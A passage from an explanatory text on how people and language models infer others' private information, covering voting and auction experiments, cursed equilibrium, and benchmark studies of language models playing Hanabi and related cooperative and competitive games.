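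Suppose the jar holds seven red balls and three blue ones, and each computer votes blue half the time when the ball is blue:

| Ball | Computers' votes | Probability | If the person votes red | If the person votes blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both red | 70% | Wins | Wins |
| Blue | Both red | 7.5% | Loses | Loses |
| Blue | One of each | 15% | Loses | Wins |
| Blue | Both blue | 7.5% | Wins | Wins |

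The person's vote changes the result only if the computers disagree. They never disagree about a red ball, so the person should vote blue even though most of the balls are red. Voting blue wins 92.5% of the time, and voting red wins 77.5%. Blue is at least as good as red in every row, so the person can find the right vote without calculating any probabilities.

Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, an earlier draft of the paper, give the results in detail. Two groups voted for 45 rounds without seeing the computers' votes, and only one of them learned the result after each round. A third group saw the computers' votes before voting. The table shows how many people then chose correctly in rounds where they also had to advise another participant:

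| What people knew | Number of people | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Votes hidden, no results after each round | 60 | 22% |
| Votes hidden, results after each round | 58 | 50% |
| Votes visible | 58 | About 75% |
| Third group again, now advising someone who can't see the votes | 58 | 21% |

Most people in the third group understood what a disagreement meant when they saw one, but few considered what one would mean if it happened, even after more than 90 rounds with visible votes. Small stakes don't explain the errors, because people in this group had learned that a single vote rarely matters and still voted correctly when theirs did.

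Most people who got it wrong followed one of two simple rules, or a mix of the two. Some voted for the more common color in the jar. Others voted for the color the computers were more likely to choose, so they had noticed the computers' rule but used it to predict votes rather than to learn about the ball.

Esponda and Vespa gave people hints by asking how likely a blue ball was if the computers disagreed, and whether their own vote could matter if the ball was red, but few changed how they voted. A written explanation of the right answer raised the share of correct voters from 28% to 57% in the group without feedback, and from 52% to 62% in the group with feedback. Many people could repeat the example from the explanation but failed once the colors were swapped.

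In another version, the computers' votes had nothing to do with the color of the ball. The person won if at least one of the three votes was right, and the rules guaranteed that at least one computer would vote red. The person should therefore have voted blue, to cover both colors. By the 40th round, only 36% of 61 people consistently voted blue. People therefore also have difficulty working through possible events before they know which one has happened, even when they don't need to infer someone else's private information.

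*Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) reviews later experiments on this difficulty. In one task, where people voted alongside computers, about 15% voted correctly. When the instructions stated that a person's vote would count only if the computers disagreed, 54% voted correctly, although the choice was the same. The rest still voted wrongly, so they must have had some further difficulty.

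Seeing the votes could help in two ways. The voter no longer has to learn from something that hasn't happened yet or compare several possible outcomes. Comparing hidden with visible votes measures both effects together. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023) designed an experiment to separate them.

People have drawn these inferences better in some experiments. Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, found that many people in several versions of a jury vote acted as if they had considered when their vote would matter. In another version, people largely failed to do this, perhaps because the other voters followed a counterintuitive strategy.

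In Hanabi, Ben is more like the group with visible votes, because he sees Ann's hint before he interprets it. But those voters knew the computers' rule, while Ben has to work out what Ann would have done with each possible hand. Ann has the harder task when she chooses a hint, because she has to imagine what Ben would conclude from hints she hasn't given.

### Cursed equilibrium

Economists had seen a similar error in auctions. Suppose an object is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only a private estimate of its value. The winner usually has one of the highest estimates, so winning suggests that the estimate was too high. Bidders who overlook this tend to pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse.

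Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, turned this error into a general model. Their players correctly predict how often others take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. Let $P(u)$ be the overall probability of action $u$, averaged over the other player's private states. A player whose degree of cursedness is $\chi$, a number between 0 and 1, acts as if the other player's policy were

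$$P_\chi(u \mid x) = \chi P(u) + (1-\chi) P(u \mid x)$$

In a $\chi$-cursed equilibrium, every player chooses an action $a$ that maximizes

$$\sum_x P(x) \sum_u P_\chi(u \mid x)\, V(a,u,x)$$

where $V$ is the player's payoff and all the probabilities take into account what the player privately knows. Applying Bayes' rule to the mistaken policy gives the player's belief after seeing an action:

$$P_\chi(x \mid u) = \chi P(x) + (1-\chi) P(x \mid u)$$

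The player's belief is a weighted average of what they thought before and what they should think now, with weight $\chi$ on the earlier belief. At $\chi = 0$ the player updates correctly, and at $\chi = 1$ they learn nothing from the other player's choice. If a hint should raise Ben's probability that a card is playable from 30% to 85%, a $\chi$ of 0.5 would raise it only to about 58%. Ben would also never rule out a hand because of Ann's choice. BAD's safeguard uses the same formula, with a weight of 0.01.

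Eyster and Rabin give the example of a used car on sale for 1,000 dollars. It is equally likely to be a bad car, worth nothing, or a good one, worth 3,000 dollars to the buyer and 2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which it is and will sell only a bad car at this price. A buyer who reasons correctly works this out and refuses. A cursed buyer thinks a car the seller is willing to sell has a $\chi/2$ chance of being good, which makes it worth $1{,}500\chi$ dollars on average. If $\chi$ is above 2/3, the cursed buyer accepts and gets a worthless car.

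The model also applies to what people infer from silence. If politicians can prove that they have nothing to hide, voters should suspect those who say nothing. Cursed voters may think that honest politicians stay silent too, so a politician with a minor secret can keep it. Eyster and Rabin found support for this in an earlier experiment. Across the experiments they analyzed, which also included auctions, trading and jury votes, any $\chi$ between 0 and 0.6 fit the data better than correct updating did, with one exception.

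But a single value of $\chi$ can't explain the results of the voting experiment. A fully cursed voter would ignore a disagreement between the computers even after seeing it, but most people understood it once they saw it. Laboratory bidders likewise make the winner's curse error less often when they can watch the others bid. In some newer versions of the theory, players therefore learn from the actions they see but neglect this information when they plan ahead.

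Another experiment that Niederle and Vespa review shows an error that cursedness doesn't predict. A company is worth 20 or 120, with equal probability, and half as much again to a buyer. The seller, a computer, accepts any offer that is at least as high as the company's value:

| Offer | If the company is worth 20 | If it is worth 120 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Gains 10 | No sale | 5 |
| 120 | Loses 90 | Gains 60 | −15 |

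A fully cursed buyer would also offer 20, because that buyer expects to get a company of average value. Esponda and Vespa make this point about an earlier version of the experiment. Yet only about 20% of people made the best offer. Those who offered 120 mostly thought about the possible gain and overlooked the loss. When both companies existed and the same offer went to both, more than twice as many people chose correctly.

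### Following other people's choices

The other players in most of these experiments were computers. In 2010 the economist Georg Weizsäcker combined data from 13 experiments in which people learned from one another. The players took turns guessing which of two states was true. Each got a private clue and saw the earlier guesses, but not the clues behind them.

Suppose each clue is right two-thirds of the time, the first two players guess A, and the third player's clue points to B. If the first two followed their own clues, each of their guesses doubles the odds of A and the third player's clue halves them, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of A and the third player should also guess A.

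Real players sometimes guess carelessly, which makes their choices less informative. Weizsäcker therefore used the records to calculate how often following the others had actually been the better choice. When going against their own clue was the better choice, players did so less than half the time. On average, they went against it only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 would have justified doing so. People therefore learn from others' choices but give them too little weight.

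Each player in these guessing experiments earns money only from their own guess, so they lose nothing when someone else is right but have no reason to help the next player. A car buyer and seller have partly opposed interests, and bidders in an auction are rivals. The voting experiment resembles a committee whose members all want the right answer, but the computers earn nothing and follow fixed rules. None of these tasks includes a partner who chooses an action to be understood, so the results may underestimate how well people can read a cooperative partner.

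People can do better in some settings. Most participants in the food-cart experiment by Baker and colleagues correctly inferred the carts' locations from a stranger's path. Regular Hanabi players on hanab.live also make far fewer mistakes than you would expect from the literal content of their hints, although they have conventions to rely on.

### Language models in Hanabi

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in Hanabi teams of two to five players. In the main tests, all the players on a team were copies of the same model. The models were:

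- OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash
- DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-3-mini
- Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick
- Mistral Medium 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet

These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. Each model played ten games per team size at each of the first two levels of help, and four of the best also played at the third. A team that lost its third life kept its points.

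| Level of help | What the model receives | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The visible cards and what hints have directly stated about each hand | Generally above 13 for reasoning models and below 10 for the others |
| Sherlock | Also a list of what each card could still be, strategy advice and instructions to calculate probabilities | About 15 to 18 for the best models |
| Mycroft | No list; the model makes its own deductions and receives its notes back on its next turn | 14.9 for Grok-3-mini and 11.3 for o4-mini |

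Most reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, scored higher with the additional help at the Sherlock level. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.9 points and o4-mini gained 0.6. All the other models except Mistral Medium 3 scored lower with it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1 points. These other models could follow simple advice such as "play safe cards" but often went wrong when they had to calculate probabilities.

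The models scored lower when they had to track the deductions themselves. Compared with the Sherlock level, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7 points, Grok-3-mini lost 2.1 and o3 lost 1.2. For five-player games, a judge model rated how well two of the models' notes matched the correct deductions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok-3-mini received 0.46 and o4-mini 0.25, and Grok-3-mini also scored more points.

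The comparison between the three levels mainly tests how well models keep track of information. The list at the Sherlock level contains only grounded information, not what a player could infer from the partner's choice of one hint over another. The Watson and Sherlock prompts also describe the current position instead of listing the moves that led to it, so a model may lack information about what else the partner could have done.

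Ramesh and colleagues tried to add this kind of inference by splitting the work among several copies of a model. One copy inferred the teammates' intentions from their earlier moves, and another made the final choice. In two-player games, the first copy's guesses made the results erratic, with one game reaching 23 points and a few ending below 10. The researchers removed that copy from the two-player version.

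The best models scored about as well as people did in the lowest-scoring quarter of 80,699 games logged on the website BoardGameGeek. People who log their games there are probably more experienced than the average player, so this result doesn't show how the models compare with beginners.

When Grok-3-mini and o4-mini played on the same team, their score fell between the scores each model got without the other. A single Grok-3-mini player added about 1.7 points even when it took only a fifth of the turns. Unlike agents trained by self-play, the language models had no private codes to misread. They may have inferred the reasons for each other's actions, or relied mostly on the literal content of the hints.

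### What fine-tuning changed

Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on game records to imitate the moves of two stronger models, o3 and Grok-3-mini. This raised its score by about 21%. It learned to give hints about 1s early and play them, but it sometimes became overconfident and lost larger games early.

Reinforcement learning helped much more. The training used about 6,000 positions from games played by o3, with a rating for each possible move. The average score over five games per team size rose from about 4.8 to 12.3 points at the Sherlock level and from about 1.7 to 8.3 at the Mycroft level. The trained model scored 4.2 points more than GPT-4.1 at the Sherlock level and came within about 3 points of o4-mini.

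The training also helped in a different cooperative game, in which ten players each propose a number and the total has to match a hidden target. Players don't see each other's guesses and are told only whether the total is too high or too low. The model's teams won about 61% of games before training and 72% afterwards. This suggests that the model learned something useful beyond Hanabi. It doesn't show that the model learned to infer what a particular partner knows, because no player in the number game has private information about the target.

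### Scoring how well a model understands the reason for a hint

*LLM-Hanabi* tests this inference more directly. Whenever a player gives a hint, the benchmark records the player's stated reason for it and their prediction of how the recipient will interpret it. It then records what the recipient thinks the reason was.

After the game, another language model compares the statements. The first-order score measures how well the recipient's interpretation matches the stated reason. The second-order score measures how well the prediction matches the recipient's interpretation. The benchmark covered 14 models: six versions of Llama, three of GPT-4.1, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each played 30 to 50 five-player games. These are some of the results, with the game scores converted to Hanabi's usual 25 points:

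| Model | First-order score (out of 100) | Second-order score (out of 100) | Game score (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87 | 68 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 72 | 7.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 59 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 70 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 21 | 0.9 |

Across all 14 models, the game score correlated more strongly with the first-order score (0.76) than with the second-order score (0.58). *LLM-Hanabi* concludes that understanding a partner's reasons matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will understand one's own reasons.

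The data do not fully support this conclusion. With only 14 models, the uncertainty ranges are roughly 0.4 to 0.9 for the first correlation and 0.1 to 0.85 for the second, so the difference could be due to chance. More capable models may also be better at both explaining hints and playing, without one causing the other. The second-order score also depends on both players, because a sensible prediction scores badly if the recipient misreads the hint.

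A high first-order score is also only limited evidence that the recipient reasoned about the partner's choice of hint. A recipient who says that a hint meant "play this card" will often match the partner's stated reason without having considered why the partner didn't give other hints. Llama 3.3 70B scored 82 for its interpretations but averaged fewer than two points per game, so either such matches are easy to get or the model could not turn what it understood into good moves.

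### Having the right information and acting on it

Predicting an action from a belief can be much easier than inferring the belief from the action. Hu and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models*, using short stories and three small models: Phi-3.5-Mini, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B. In each story, something changes, and a character either notices or doesn't. When told what the character believed, all three models predicted the character's action almost perfectly, but they were less accurate at inferring the belief from the action.

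Hu and Zhu improved these backward inferences considerably without retraining the models. Their program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and increasingly favors versions to which the model assigns a higher overall probability. A wrong answer may therefore reflect the method used to generate it as well as the model's ability to infer.

A model can also choose the wrong move when it has the right advice. Sun and colleagues gave language models six Hanabi positions, each requiring a particular inference. Gemini 2.5 Flash always found the right move in five of them, including one where it had to learn from the fact that its partner had not given a hint. It did not always find the right move in the finesse position, which was to wait.

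In that position, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and weaker model, waited in 80% of trials when given a correct written account of the players' beliefs, 10% when given no account, and about 4% when given a false one. It could use the correct beliefs when given them but rarely worked them out itself.

Llama 3.1 70B correctly waited in all 20 trials without advice, and in all 20 when it had to choose one of three moves suggested by a planning program. When it was given the same suggestions but could choose any move, it waited in only 10% of trials, although the program had ranked waiting first. Two Gemini models nearly always followed the program's advice. A wrong move therefore doesn't prove that a model couldn't make the inference, since Llama's choice changed with how it received the correct advice.

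In full games, mostly with these same kinds of models, removing the record of earlier moves raised the average from 2.8 to 4.2 points. Players need the evidence in that record to interpret a partner's choices, but the longer prompt apparently hurt the models more than the evidence helped them. Adding written conventions raised the average to 6.4, though only over five games. A related version that also asked the model to track its partner's knowledge averaged 3.9 over 12 games.

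*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested models that process images as well as text. Two characters in a virtual room face two boxes, and only one character knows which box contains money. That character should help the other find the money in the cooperative version and prevent the other from finding it in the competitive version. The characters communicate through movement, gaze and facial expression for ten rounds and also speak in three of them. At the end, the box nearer to the uninformed character opens.

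The study covered 11 such models: two versions of LLaVA, three of Qwen3-VL, five of InternVL3.5 and MiniCPM-V 4.5. Each played 200 games. Most did not consistently move or look toward the right box when they knew where it was. When one character sent clear signals, the other usually failed to use them. Telling the informed character to consider what the other believed did not reliably change its behavior.

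The informed character already knew where the money was, so its failure was clearly in how it acted. The other character's failure is harder to interpret, because it may have misread the signals or understood them and still gone to the wrong box. A program with a separate component for tracking beliefs succeeded in every version, but it also differs from the models in other ways, so its success doesn't show that the models failed because they lacked this component. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the results are also weak evidence about larger ones.

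### Good play without a good model of the other player

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measured play and prediction separately in a competitive game of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose one of two options. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. The opponents were programs with known rules, so the researchers could calculate each opponent's true beliefs and the probability of its next action.

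The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose good actions. Against one of the more sophisticated opponents, its average result rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A version that also learned to state its reasoning before each action improved in both roles too. But when it had to estimate the probability of the opponent's next action, its mean squared error was 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 50%.

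A model can play well with such poor estimates because the best choice depends only on which action is more likely. A seeker should make the same choice whether it puts the probability of the opponent's action at 51% or 99%. The test of these estimates covered only six recorded games, and the model answered in a different format from the one it used in play.

Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, the newest model in any of these studies, with different information about the opponent:

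| What GPT-5.4 knew besides the earlier moves | Result |
|---|---|
| The opponent's exact rules | Calculated the opponent's next action probability almost exactly in 96% of 54 cases |
| Nothing | Estimated the opponent's beliefs less accurately than a constant answer of 50% would have |
| The opponent's true belief about GPT-5.4's next action | Chose the best action in 96% of 54 cases, compared with 67% when it used its own estimate |

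GPT-5.4 could therefore follow the reasoning when it knew the rules and use a correct belief when given one, but it had trouble working out the belief from the opponent's moves. It could have chosen well by applying a simple rule to the supplied belief, so the bottom row doesn't show that it understood the opponent's reasoning.

Cooperation could make this inference easier, because a Hanabi partner wants to be understood, while a hide-and-seek opponent benefits from being hard to predict. But Hanabi has many more hidden states and possible actions, and players see the same choice repeated far less often.

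### What a Hanabi score can show

A high score shows that a team plays well, but not how its members reached their decisions. First-level off-belief learning agents ignore their partners' reasons for giving a hint, yet they outscore the best language models in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. A player could therefore score as high as those models without learning anything from the partner's choice of one hint over another.

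Players can also score low for reasons other than failing to make the inference. Some of the models in that study forgot which cards they had hints about, played a 5 on a stack that still needed a 3, or took too many risks. Scores depend on the test too. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in that study's two-player games with a copy of itself, but about 6 in another benchmark, SPIN-Bench.

A useful control would change only what the partner passed over. A tester could give the model Ann's hint about the red card, from the opening example, in two positions, one with the third player's playable blue 1 and one without it. A model that gives the same answer in both is not taking the alternative into account.

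Another control is a partner who picks hints at random. This should not affect how well a player interprets hints if it relies only on their literal meaning, but a player who looks for a reason behind each hint will infer reasons that don't exist and should lose more lives, unless it notices that the hints are chosen at random.

A tester can measure how much a player learns from a partner's choice by using a partner with known habits and asking the player for probabilities instead of moves. Under the habits in the earlier table about Ben's new card, the correct probability that the card is playable falls from 30% to just under 10% when Ann gives another hint. A player who ignores her choice will stay at 30%. If a player answers 20%, the formula for cursed equilibrium gives a $\chi$ of about 0.5, so the player has made about half of the correct update. The tester can then supply the correct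 probability and see whether the player's move improves.
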